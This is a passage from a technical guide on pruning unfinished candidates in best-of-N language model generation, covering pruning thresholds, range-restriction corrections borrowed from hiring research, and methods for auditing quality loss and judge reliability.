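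The effect of pruning also depends on the size of the starting pool. Park and colleagues found that pruning was slightly harmful with 8 solutions, neutral at about 16 and slightly helpful from 24 upwards. It saved 28.8% of the whole model's computation. Their figure of about half counts only attention, the part of the model whose computation grows with the square of the response's length.

### Thresholds that change with the prompt

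All the schedules above, and the formula from Bi and colleagues in the previous section, keep a fixed share of the candidates. This makes compute use easy to plan, but it keeps too many candidates when one scores far above the rest and too few when the scores are nearly tied.

A rule based on the gap from the highest score adjusts to this. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to searches that build solutions step by step, dropping a partial solution only if its score is too far below the highest. It illustrates the danger of keeping a fixed share with a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Three possible first moves score 82, 80 and 76, and only the move scored 76 leads to a solution. Keeping the top two removes that move, while any rule that tolerates a gap of 6 keeps it.

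To set the tolerated gap, Qian and colleagues run the search on held-out tasks without the new rule. A checker identifies which partial solutions could still have succeeded, and for each task they record the largest gap between such a partial solution and the leader. They then choose a threshold that covers a set share of these gaps. If new tasks resemble the held-out ones, at least one workable partial solution should survive at every stage in about that share of them. The guarantee applies only to the path the search takes without the new rule, because pruning can lead the search to partial solutions that the held-out runs never reached.

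The method saved about 9% of requests to the language model and 10% of tokens with a budget of 500 requests per task. With budgets of 100 and 200, it also improved the results, probably because the search wasted fewer requests. To apply the same approach to a staged best-of-N system, one would measure how far the eventual winner trails the leader at the cut on each pilot prompt, then set the gap wide enough to keep the winner on, say, 95% of those prompts.

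Scoring each opening many times doesn't make it safe to cut one that trails by a narrow margin. In a test on planning short routes between 50 points, Qian and colleagues averaged 16 scores for each option. At the decision points they label as conflicts, the best option still ranked fifth on average, and keeping the top four removed it 64% of the time. The label suggests these were the hard cases, so the overall rate may be much lower. Averaging reduces random variation, but not a scorer's consistent bias against one kind of opening. If each score can be biased by up to L in either direction, their proof guarantees a safe deletion only when the true gap exceeds 4L, however many times the system scores each option.

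### Comparing a candidate with the best result so far

When candidates run one after another, the system can compare each new one with those already finished. *GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to decide when to abandon an attempt at a task such as buying a product in a simulated shop. Its predictor estimates the attempt's expected gain over the best score so far, counting any worse result as zero gain.

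Ranking attempts by their expected gain over the best result so far can give a very different order from ranking them by expected score. Suppose the best result so far is 0.55. One attempt will certainly score 0.50, and another has a 10% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. The first has the higher expected score, but continuing it gains nothing. The second has an expected gain of 0.045, which may justify continuing it. The same applies to best-of-N, where a candidate affects the output only if it is selected. An early score trained to predict the average final score will therefore be too low for risky openings that sometimes lead to excellent responses.

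Zhao and colleagues choose the stopping threshold by replaying recorded complete attempts. For each threshold, they calculate how much worse the best result would have been and how many tokens the system would have saved. The relative loss must stay within a set limit, such as 1% or 5%, at every number of attempts from 1 to 15. They pick the threshold that uses the fewest tokens within that limit, and if no threshold meets it, the system finishes every attempt. In their tests on new tasks, this method generally used fewer tokens than an alternative that predicts failure, although the alternative was competitive in one of the nine combinations of model and task.

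Some methods vary the number of candidates before or during generation without ranking them individually. *MARS* (2026) pauses every 2,048 tokens and extracts an answer from each unfinished solution, using at most 50 more tokens, to help decide whether to stop the whole group. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the language model's internal state before it starts writing to predict how many solutions a question needs. This method reduced waiting time and memory use by over half and changed accuracy by less than 2%.

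Part of that saving comes from questions where extra candidates make no difference. Wang and colleagues define the right number for a question as the smallest that gives its best accuracy, so a question the model always gets wrong needs only one candidate. This saves computation under a fixed budget, but it could be a mistake if a slightly larger pool would have contained the first correct answer.

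### Testing a schedule before using it

The replay method also works for ordinary early screening. A team can generate complete responses for a few hundred prompts, score each one at several points, and then apply any schedule to the saved scores without generating more text. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) does this for image generation. For each point where the pool could be halved, it reports how often the eventual best image survives and how much the final score falls when that image is cut.

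The image results don't apply to text, because an unfinished image can already give the scorer a rough version of the whole picture, while an unfinished response is missing its ending. A team can still make the same two measurements for text and plot them against the number of tokens generated. A cut is worth considering where the loss in final score has become small and most of the computation remains.

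If a team tries many schedules on the same responses, the winner's lead will be partly due to luck. Park and colleagues' default schedule ranked only 71st of the 340 on the mathematics problems. They preferred it because it did better on a science test and with a model from a different family, but because they used those results to choose it, the results are no longer an independent check. Zhao and colleagues kept separate sets of 200 tasks for choosing the threshold and for testing it. A team should do the same and draw both sets from the prompts it expects to serve, because the best time to cut depends on how long the responses are and how soon their quality begins to show.

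## Checking the early score when only survivors are finished

A schedule that worked in testing can fail in live use if the prompts change or the developers update the model. A live system finishes only the survivors, so the easiest check is to correlate their early and final scores. That correlation can be far lower than it would be across all responses, even when the early score works as planned, because the cut removes most of the variation in early scores.

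### Why the correlation falls among survivors

In the 64-to-16 system, early and final scores have a correlation of 0.60 across all candidates. The cut removes candidates with low early scores but does not change the line relating the two scores. Its slope is still 0.6, so a survivor with an early score of 2 has an expected final score of 1.2.

The cut does change the spread of the scores. Among the top quarter, early scores have a variance of only 0.24, or a standard deviation of 0.49. Final scores keep more of their spread, with the standard deviation of 0.85 from the earlier calculation. A correlation is the slope multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so

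correlation among survivors = 0.6 × 0.49 / 0.85 = 0.35

This is range restriction. In general, let u be the standard deviation of the early score among survivors divided by its standard deviation among all candidates. A true correlation of ρ then becomes

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Keeping half the candidates would lower the correlation from 0.60 to 0.41, and keeping a tenth would lower it to 0.29. A team that treated 0.35 as the true correlation would expect the cut to lower the final score by 0.22 standard deviations, about three times the actual loss of 0.07, and might discard a good early score as a result.

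The standard correction runs the calculation backwards. With U = 1/u,

ρ = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is 0.346 and U is 2.034, so the numerator is 0.704, the denominator is 1.173 and the corrected correlation is 0.60. Psychologists call this formula Thorndike's Case II. It needs the standard deviation of early scores across all 64 candidates, so the system has to keep the scores of the candidates it drops. The correction also magnifies sampling error, roughly doubling both the estimate and its standard error when r is close to zero.

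### Direct and indirect restriction

The example above is direct restriction, because the cut acts on one of the two scores being correlated. Restriction is indirect when the cut acts on a third variable, as when a team cuts on Z and then correlates the final score with true quality. *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with three variables, each pair correlated at 0.50. The correlation between two of them falls to 0.33 if only the top half on one of those two is kept, and to 0.41 if the cut is made on the third instead.

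Because of this difference, comparing the early and final scores only among survivors is unfair to the early score. Suppose the early score has a validity of 0.30, the final score has a validity of 0.50, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.60. If only the top quarter of responses by early score survive, the validities among survivors are 0.15 and 0.44. The early score then looks about a third as valid as the final score, when it is really three-fifths as valid.

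Selecting on a combination of scores can distort correlations much more. In a simulation by Sackett and colleagues, two tests correlated at 0.50 among all applicants but at only 0.05 among the half selected for the highest sum of the two scores. Applicants who scored low on one test were selected only if they scored high on the other, which nearly cancelled the positive correlation. The Case II formula raised the estimate only to 0.07, while a correction that modelled selection on the sum recovered the original 0.50.

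They found the same thing in real data from 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium who had passed an entrance exam. Scores on the exam's science and cognitive ability tests correlated at just 0.13 among these students. Correcting for selection on the overall exam score raised the estimate to 0.46, while the Case II formula raised it only to 0.16. A team that drops unfinished responses based on the sum of a reward model's score and the language model's confidence could likewise wrongly conclude from the survivors that the two signals are almost unrelated.

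Selecting on one test and then on the other distorts the correlation between them less. At the same overall selection rate, it lowered the correlation from 0.50 to 0.35, and the Case II correction restored it to 0.48.

### What two hurdles leave intact

Human judges are expensive, so a team may ask them to rate only the survivors with the highest final scores. Candidates then pass two hurdles before anyone measures their true quality. Mendoza and colleagues worked out what this does to the data. Every correlation among those who pass both hurdles is biased, but two regressions are not:

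- the regression of X on Z, if it includes everyone who passed the first hurdle;
- the regression of Y on Z and X together, among those who passed both.

These regressions remain valid despite the selection because each includes every score that decided who got through. Among candidates with the same early and final scores, those the judges rate are no better or worse on average than those they don't. The regression of Y on X alone doesn't include all of these scores. A candidate with a mediocre final score needed a good early score to get through, so the relationship between X and Y partly reflects Z.

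Take the earlier example in which the early score has a validity of 0.45, the final score has a validity of 0.50, and the two correlate at 0.60. Judges rate only the four of the 16 survivors with the highest final scores. Among those four, both scores correlate with true quality at only about 0.2. But the regression of quality on both scores still gives the right weights, 0.23 for Z and 0.36 for X, apart from sampling error. The validities follow from these weights and the corrected correlation between the scores:

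validity of Z = 0.23 + 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.45

validity of X = 0.23 × 0.60 + 0.36 = 0.50

The order of the calculation matters. The team first uses all 16 survivors to find how Z and X are related, then uses the four judged responses to find how quality depends on both. This works for scores in the units of the full pool. With raw scores, the team also has to work out the variances of X and Y across all candidates. Mendoza and colleagues do this by adding back the variation that the cuts removed.

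### Filling in the missing scores

Each extra hurdle adds another set of equations, so Mendoza and colleagues recommend treating the whole problem as a missing-data problem. The system has an early score for every candidate, a final score for some and a quality rating for fewer still. Two standard methods can estimate the correlations from this incomplete data.

The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the means, variances and correlations. It uses that guess and the observed scores to estimate the average of each missing value and how uncertain it is. It then re-estimates the correlations from the completed table and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Multiple imputation instead creates many complete tables, filling each gap with a random plausible value each time. The team analyses each table and averages the results. The differences between tables contribute to a standard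 error, which EM doesn't readily provide.

A test of both methods used 300 simulated cases in which all three correlations were 0.50. Selection kept the 200 cases with the highest Z scores, then the 100 of those with the highest X scores. Among the final 100, the two scores' correlations with Y were both about 0.25. Multiple imputation with 20 tables raised the estimates to 0.40 and 0.45, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.10. With only 10 tables, the estimates were about 0.30 and 0.35. The number of tables alone made a large difference, and adding more takes little computation, so a team has little reason to stop at 20.

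Both methods depend on a condition that statisticians call "missing at random", which means that whether a value is missing depends only on values the team has recorded. A cut on the early score meets this condition if the system stores that score for every candidate, but not if it keeps only the survivors' scores or later recomputes the scores with a newer reward model.

The condition also fails if candidates are dropped for an unrecorded reason. Mendoza and colleagues give the example of an employer who occasionally hires people based on another, undisclosed measure. In a language model system, a safety filter might remove some responses, or a time limit might stop the longest. The bias depends on how strongly the unrecorded reason affects selection and how closely it correlates with the recorded scores. Engineers can't detect the problem from the recorded data, so they have to check the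 code for every way a candidate can be dropped.

### How hiring research may have over-corrected

A correction can also mislead when it uses a wrong value of U taken from another source. In 2022 and 2023, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that hiring researchers had made this mistake for decades and had overstated the validity of many common tests.

The argument depends on the difference between predictive and concurrent studies of a test. In a predictive study, applicants take the test before the employer hires anyone, so researchers can compare the spread of scores among applicants and employees. In a concurrent study, existing employees take the test, and usually nobody knows how applicants would have scored. Large reviews calculated an average U from predictive studies and applied it to all the studies they covered, about 80% of which were concurrent. But employees in a concurrent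 study were rarely hired based on that test, so the restriction is indirect and often slight.

Suppose a concurrent study finds a correlation of 0.25 and the true U is 1.05. Correcting with that U gives 0.26, but correcting with a U of 1.5 taken from predictive studies gives 0.36.

Sackett and colleagues left out the correction where they saw no sound basis for it. They estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests for job performance at 0.31, down from 0.51 in a much-cited 1998 review. The estimates for work sample tests and unstructured interviews fell by 0.21 and 0.19. Structured interviews had the highest validity, at 0.42. These revisions affect which tests seem worth using. Removing the cognitive test from a set of six would lower the set's validity from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new figures, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old ones.

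Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the reasons for not correcting concurrent studies. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, called the advice sweeping, since making no correction means assuming that U is exactly 1. They cited evidence that employees' scores on cognitive tests typically have only 70% to 80% of the unrestricted spread, and older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar validities. Where applicant data are missing, they would estimate the spread from national figures for job applicants, lowered because applicants for any one job are more alike.

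Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that severe restriction is uncommon in concurrent studies. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (2024), Steel and Fariborzi traced some of the over-correction to the use of national norms instead of recent local applicant pools. The debate was still going in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues argued for the continued use of these tests in their paper *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

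Both sides accept the correction formulas but disagree about how much applicants' scores varied in studies that never measured that variation. A system that logs every early score can calculate U from its own candidates.

The problem returns when a team tests a new early scorer on responses that survived an old one. This is a concurrent study, and the restriction is greater the more similar the two scorers are. After a top-quarter cut on the old score, a new score that correlates with it at 0.5 keeps 90% of its spread, but one that correlates at 0.9 keeps only 62%. Sackett and colleagues describe the equivalent in hiring, where an employer replaces one company's test with a similar test from another. Saving the openings of dropped responses as well as their scores solves the problem, because the new scorer can then score all 64 openings and the team can measure the restriction without finishing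 any more responses.

### Finishing some of the rejected candidates

Even with the right U, a correction assumes that the straight line fitted to the survivors continues below the cut with the same scatter around it, and the survivors provide no evidence about this. In the earlier example, where the early score detected only misunderstandings of the question, the two scores correlated at 0.6 across all candidates. Nearly every survivor had understood the question, so the correlation among survivors would be about zero, and the correction would leave it there.

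Hiring researchers rarely see how rejected applicants would have performed, but the US Army Air Forces found out during the Second World War. From late 1943 to early 1944, its Aviation Psychology Program let about 1,000 men enter pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. They came through the usual recruiting channels and trained alongside thousands of regular cadets, who had no way to identify them. Psychologists found that the men with low scores were very poor prospects.

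For a language model, the same experiment takes some extra tokens, and no user has to see the results. On a random sample of prompts, the system picks a few rejected candidates at random and finishes them in the background, with the same model and settings it uses for survivors. Finishing four of the 48 rejected candidates takes 1,200 more tokens, which increases the tokens generated for that prompt by 11%. If the team does this on one prompt in 20, total generation rises by about half a percent.

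Each finished reject stands for several others, so the analysis has to weight it by the number it represents. Four rejects sampled from 48 get a weight of 12 each, and the 16 survivors get a weight of 1 each. In the main example, leaving out the weights would give a correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.60. The sampling doesn't have to be uniform, as long as every rejected candidate has a known chance of selection. A team that cares most about near misses could finish two of the 16 candidates just below the cut, with a weight of 8 each, and two of the 32 below those, with a weight of 16 each.

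Rating rejected candidates also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose judges can rate eight responses to each of 300 prompts, and the early score has a validity of 0.30. If they rate only survivors, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, even if the straight-line assumption is correct. If they rate four survivors and four rejects, the standard error is about 0.02, because the early scores vary much more. With both groups rated, a plot of quality against early score will also show whether the line bends at the cut.

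For each candidate, the system should log:

- the opening, its length in tokens and its early score, with the version of the scorer;
- the cutoff, and the reason the candidate stopped (the cut, a time limit, a filter or a normal ending);
- the version and settings of the language model;
- for rejected candidates, the chance that the system would pick them for finishing;
- the final score and the judges' ratings, if there are any.

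Judges should see the survivors and rejects in random order, without scores or labels. Having two judges rate some of the same responses helps measure their disagreement, which lowers every validity. If their ratings correlate at 0.50, an observed validity of 0.30 corresponds to 0.30/√0.50, or 0.42, for a perfectly consistent judge. Sackett and colleagues recommend making this correction before the one for range restriction when the judges' agreement also comes from a selected group. They add that the higher of two estimates of agreement is the cautious choice, because lower agreement produces a larger correction. The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If confident writing impresses both judges, they will agree more, and the correction will not account for their shared bias.

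### When both scores share an error

If the team finishes a sample of rejected candidates but compares the early score only with the final score, it will get an accurate estimate of how well the two scores agree. It may still learn little about how well the early score predicts true quality. The published correlations between partial and final rewards in the previous two sections have this limitation.

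Suppose the final score depends on true quality Y and on an error E, such as a liking for confident writing. The early score depends on the same two things, but much less on quality:

X = 0.6Y + 0.8E

Z = 0.1Y + 0.8E + noise

Y and the shared error E are independent, each with a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 0.35, so the early score Z also has a variance of 1. The correlation between Z and the final score X is the sum of the products of their matching coefficients, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.70. The shared error contributes 0.64 of this. The final score has a validity, or correlation with Y, of 0.60, compared with only 0.10 for the early score.

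A team that knows the first two correlations might multiply them, giving the early score a validity of 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. It would expect a top-quarter cut to raise average true quality by 0.42 × 1.27, or 0.53 standard deviations. The real increase is 0.10 × 1.27, or 0.13. Multiplying fails here because the early score contains information about true quality that the final score doesn't. When two responses have the same final score, the one with the higher early score probably got more of its final score from confident writing and less from merit.

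The two known correlations barely limit the third. If Z and X correlate at 0.70 and X has a validity of 0.60, the validity of Z could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. Only a separate measure of quality can narrow this range.

The final output loses less quality than the survivors' average suggests. The staged system gains about 1.3 standard deviations in true quality, compared with 1.41 for full best-of-64 and 1.21 for full best-of-28. Nearly all the responses that survive the cut have a high value of E, so E varies less among them and the final score ranks them better by merit. The final score's validity is 0.69 among survivors, compared with 0.60 across all candidates.

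Here, range restriction has raised a correlation. A team that assumed restriction always lowers correlations might apply the Case II formula to the final score, which would move the estimate from 0.69 to 0.77, further from the true value. Regressing Y on both scores gives weights of −0.63 for Z, a sign of the shared error, and 1.04 for X. The two-hurdle method uses these weights to get the correct value, −0.63 × 0.70 + 1.04 = 0.60.

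Finding that weight requires ratings of true quality. A second reward model can substitute for them if its errors are unrelated to the first model's. Suppose its score also has a validity of 0.60 but contains none of E. Its correlation with the early score would be 0.06, and dividing by 0.60 gives the early score's correct validity, 0.10. If it contained half as much of E as the first model's score does, the correlation would be 0.38, and the same calculation would give 0.63. Two reward models trained on similar preference data could easily share that much error, so a team should check the second model against human ratings or known answers before relying on it.

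## Measuring how much quality the final responses lose

A team can use correlations to predict how much quality an early cut will lose, but it can also measure the loss directly in the final responses. To do this, it finishes every candidate for a sample of prompts, works out which response the staged system would have returned, and compares that response with the ones other methods would have chosen from the same candidates. This takes far more computation per prompt than finishing a few rejected candidates in live use.

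### Replaying the cuts

The audit has six steps.

1. Draw prompts at random from those the system serves, including easy and nearly impossible ones.
2. Generate all N candidates to the end with the live model and settings. Save each candidate's early score at every cut and its final score.
3. Apply the cuts to the saved early scores and record which response the staged system would have returned.
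4. Find what four other methods would have returned from the same candidates: full best-of-N, best-of-M for the smaller pool M that costs as much as the staged system, random choice, and perfect selection, which returns the truly best candidate.
5. Get the true quality of the responses from a source that has seen neither score.
6. Average each method's results over all the prompts.

Two of these comparisons can be computed exactly. The expected quality of a random choice is the average quality of all N candidates. For best-of-M, the probability of choosing the candidate with the k-th highest final score is C(N − k, M − 1) / C(N, M), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each candidate's quality by this probability and summing the results gives the average quality of the chosen response over every possible pool of M candidates.

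Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, used a replay to compare ten methods that stop a model's reasoning early. They counted the tokens each method generated to decide whether to stop, and a team should include these tokens when it works out M. They note that a replay makes the same decisions as a live run if the text, settings and scores are identical and the method doesn't alter the text still to come. A simple cut meets these conditions, but beam search doesn't because it grows new branches from the survivors. If a system cuts whenever memory fills up, the replay also has to reproduce the memory limit.

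Once the responses exist, further replays take very little computation. In the image study *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, generating and scoring the images for 100 prompts took 39 processor-hours with the largest model, and searching through possible schedules then took 40 minutes on an ordinary computer. *Divergent Paths* (2026) replayed completed runs to choose early-stopping settings before trying them in compute-intensive live training.

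### A small audit with invented data

The data in this table are invented. Each of four prompts has six candidates, listed from the highest early score to the lowest. Each cell gives a candidate's final score and then its true quality, both out of 10. The cut comes a quarter of the way through each response and keeps only the two candidates in the first two columns.

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
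|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8 | 6, 7 | 7, 6 | 5, 6 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| B | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 9, 9 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 3, 2 |
| C | 7, 8 | 5, 6 | 6, 9 | 4, 5 | 8, 4 | 3, 4 |
| D | 7, 2 | 5, 1 | 8, 9 | 6, 8 | 4, 8 | 3, 8 |

On prompt A, the staged system and full best-of-6 return the same response. On B, the cut drops the best candidate, so the staged system returns a response with a quality of 7 instead of 9. On C, the fifth candidate's final score is too high, so full best-of-6 returns it, with a quality of 4. The staged system drops that candidate early and returns a response with a quality of 8. On D, the cut drops four good responses and keeps two harmful ones.

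The staged system generates the first quarter of six responses and then the remaining three quarters of two of them, which adds up to three full responses. The alternative that uses the same amount of compute is therefore best-of-3.

| Method | Average true quality | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.00 | 17% | 0% |
| Staged system | 6.25 | 25% | 9% |
| Best-of-3 | 6.90 | 41% | 33% |
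| Full best-of-6 | 7.50 | 75% | 55% |
| Perfect selection | 8.75 | 100% | 100% |

An audit can report five measures:

- Loss in final score is the final score of full best-of-N's output minus that of the staged output. Here it is 0, 2, 1 and 1 on the four prompts, an average of 1.0.
- Loss in true quality is the same difference in true quality. Here it is 0, 2, −4 and 7, an average of 1.25.
- The survival rate is how often the best candidate passes every cut. "Best" can mean the candidate with the highest final score or the truly best one, so the team has to say which. Here both survive only on prompt A, a rate of 25%.
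- Top-1 accuracy is how often the output is the truly best candidate.
- Recovery, as before, is the share of perfect selection's gain that a method achieves. For the staged system it is (6.25 − 6.00) / (8.75 − 6.00), or 9%. The averaging has to come before the division, because the ratio is undefined for a prompt whose candidates are all equally good.

The two losses can differ greatly on the same prompt. On prompt D, the final score falls by only 1 while true quality falls by 7, so a team that tracked only final scores would miss the drop in quality.

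Survival rates can overstate the damage, as they did in the 64-to-16 example. In the image study, the eventual best image survived a cut from eight to four about 80% of the time, yet the two stronger image models lost only about 0.01 in final score on average, compared with the 0.67 and 0.29 they had gained from choosing the best of four images. A high survival rate can also make a pruning rule look better than it is. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the best branch of a computation survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions, but in 35 of the 48 tasks every branch led to the same result, so any rule would have kept a best one. Replaying the cut at random, with the same number of candidates kept, shows how much better the early score does than chance.

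### Splitting the loss between the cut and the final choice

A staged system can fall short of perfect selection because the cut dropped the best candidate or because the final score chose the wrong survivor. The quality of the best survivor separates these:

shortfall = (best of all candidates − best survivor) + (best survivor − output)

In the invented data, the best survivors have qualities of 8, 8, 8 and 2, an average of 6.5. The total shortfall is 8.75 − 6.25, or 2.5. The cut accounts for 2.25 of it (8.75 − 6.5), and the final choice accounts for the other 0.25 (6.5 − 6.25).

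Removing the cut would raise quality by only 1.25, to 7.5, rather than by 2.25, because the final score makes mistakes when choosing among all six candidates. Making the final score perfect but keeping the cut would raise quality by 0.25. Making both changes would raise it by 2.5, which is 1.0 more than the sum of the separate gains. For a team deciding what to fix first, the separate gains are more useful than the split, which describes only where the best candidates were lost.

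With right-or-wrong answers, the split becomes a product. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, write final accuracy as the share of prompts with a correct answer in the pool, multiplied by the share of those on which the system chooses a correct answer. An early cut adds one factor in the middle:

accuracy = P(some candidate is correct) × P(a correct one survives, if there is one) × P(the system chooses a correct one, if one survives)

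*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested early pruning on 180 logic questions. At least one of six finished answers was correct on 83.3% of the questions, but the pruned system returned a correct answer on only 45.6%. Pruning and the final choice together therefore lost a correct answer on nearly half of the questions that had one.

Ma and colleagues add that a correct answer can reach the final selection step in a form the system can't use, such as a number when the question requires a letter. Repairing and reformatting the candidates raised one small model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 5.6% to 19.2% with the same final selector. An audit should count these failures separately because less aggressive screening or a better reward model won't fix them.

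The loss from the final choice is also limited. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) proves a bound for two-stage selection of training data. Under this bound, when a system picks a single item, the output can be worse than the best survivor by at most twice the largest error in the final score, with both on the same scale. The worst case occurs when the score underrates the best survivor and overrates a poor one, each by that largest error. The loss from the cut is limited only by the full range of quality among the candidates.

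### Why an overall correlation can look good

Many teams check a scorer by correlating its scores with human ratings across a large set of prompts and responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well that correlation predicts the quality of best-of-N choices.

The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. Two came from a Llama 70B model with the same instructions, a third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and the system chose the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The study treated reference scores supplied with the dataset as true quality, though Landesberg cautions that they are only a proxy for it.

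The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. Top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 25% for random choice.

Differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt, explain the gap. They accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

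overall = r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The between-prompt correlation has a weight of 0.77 and the within-prompt correlation a weight of 0.22. The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, so it contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that could not rank responses to the same prompt at all would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that ranked them perfectly would reach only 0.63.

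The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide, because under the normal model it equals recovery when there are no ties. By the earlier formula, the gain from choosing by a score is the score's validity times the selection intensity. Perfect selection has a validity of 1, so dividing the score's gain by the gain from perfect selection gives the score's validity, whatever the number of candidates.

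Landesberg's results for six judges fit this well. The last five rows come from a sample of 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

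Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge. Landesberg also gives a table of targets in which a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, but GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% with a correlation of 0.27. The rule that recovery equals correlation therefore seems the better guide.

Ties probably explain part of GPT-5's shortfall. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt were ties. When Landesberg instead asked GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better, the share of ties on 7,000 pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures were inflated because 500 of the pairs were easy ones that included a deliberately unhelpful response.

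This improvement didn't carry over to choosing among four responses. When the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt, recovery was 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, compared with 26.2% using ordinary scores, and 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, compared with 79.8%. The pairwise comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. For an early cut from 64 candidates, judging every pair would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt. Averaging repeated scores can break ties with less computation. Scoring each response five times reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%.

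The choice of candidates also affects the results. When Landesberg added the unhelpful responses to the pool, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original responses apart. An audit should therefore use the candidates that the live system generates. Landesberg's closest test to this used four responses from a single model and found 2.2% recovery, but it covered only 24 prompts.

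Landesberg tested only finished responses, so applying these results to early scores is an inference. The arithmetic of the overall correlation holds for any score. The problem could be worse for early scores because the candidates have less text in which to differ, but only a test on unfinished responses could show that.

### Who supplies true quality

People are the obvious source of quality judgments, but they disagree. In *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), two people independently judged whether each response followed each of its instructions, and their agreement was 0.67 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people ranked the responses to a prompt, their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.76 with the final reference ranking. The best language model scored 0.61, and every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2. A second reward model is therefore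 a poor measure of true quality on this kind of task.

Checking responses for correctness avoids disagreement about their quality, but is only possible for some tasks. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 32 responses to each prompt from a single model and checked them automatically. They plotted how often a reward model's choice was correct as the pool grew from 1 to 32 responses, alongside the best possible result. They left out most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. That makes sense for comparing reward models, but an audit of a live system should keep those prompts, since they include the hard ones, where discarding responses early does the most damage.

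A language model judge can rate many more responses than people can, but its errors distort comparisons. Suppose 80% of full best-of-N's outputs are good and 75% of the staged system's are. The judge passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. It will pass 78% of the first group and 75% of the second, so a real loss of five points looks like three. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, then corrects for them:

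corrected share = (share passed − share of bad responses passed) / (share of good responses passed − share of bad responses passed)

This recovers the true 80% and 75%. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction can fail badly when the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. An early cut could easily cause this. If the cut favours confident openings and the judge also rates confident writing higher, the judge might pass half of the staged system's bad responses instead of 30%. It would then pass 80% of the staged outputs, and the correction would raise that to 83%, making the staged system appear three points better when it is really five points worse.

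Fiedler found a reversal of this kind when comparing two models on biology questions. One judge could barely tell the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better on the second model's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The remedy is to have people label a sample of outputs from each selection method and estimate the judge's errors separately for each.

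Random errors in the ratings cause a different problem. If the errors are unrelated to how the system chose its outputs, they average out and leave the average loss in true quality unbiased. They do inflate the ceiling, because the candidate with the highest rating usually owes part of that rating to luck. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of this overestimate when one evaluator picks the best of N items:

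overestimate = √(V(1 − λ)) × m

Here V is the variance of the rating errors, λ is the share of the ratings' variance that reflects real differences, and m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. If the true quality of 64 candidates has a standard deviation of 1 and the rating errors are equally large, V is 1 and λ is 0.5. The highest-rated candidate then has an average rating of 3.31 but an average true quality of 1.66, while perfect selection would reach 2.34. A method that truly recovers 50% would appear to recover only 35%.

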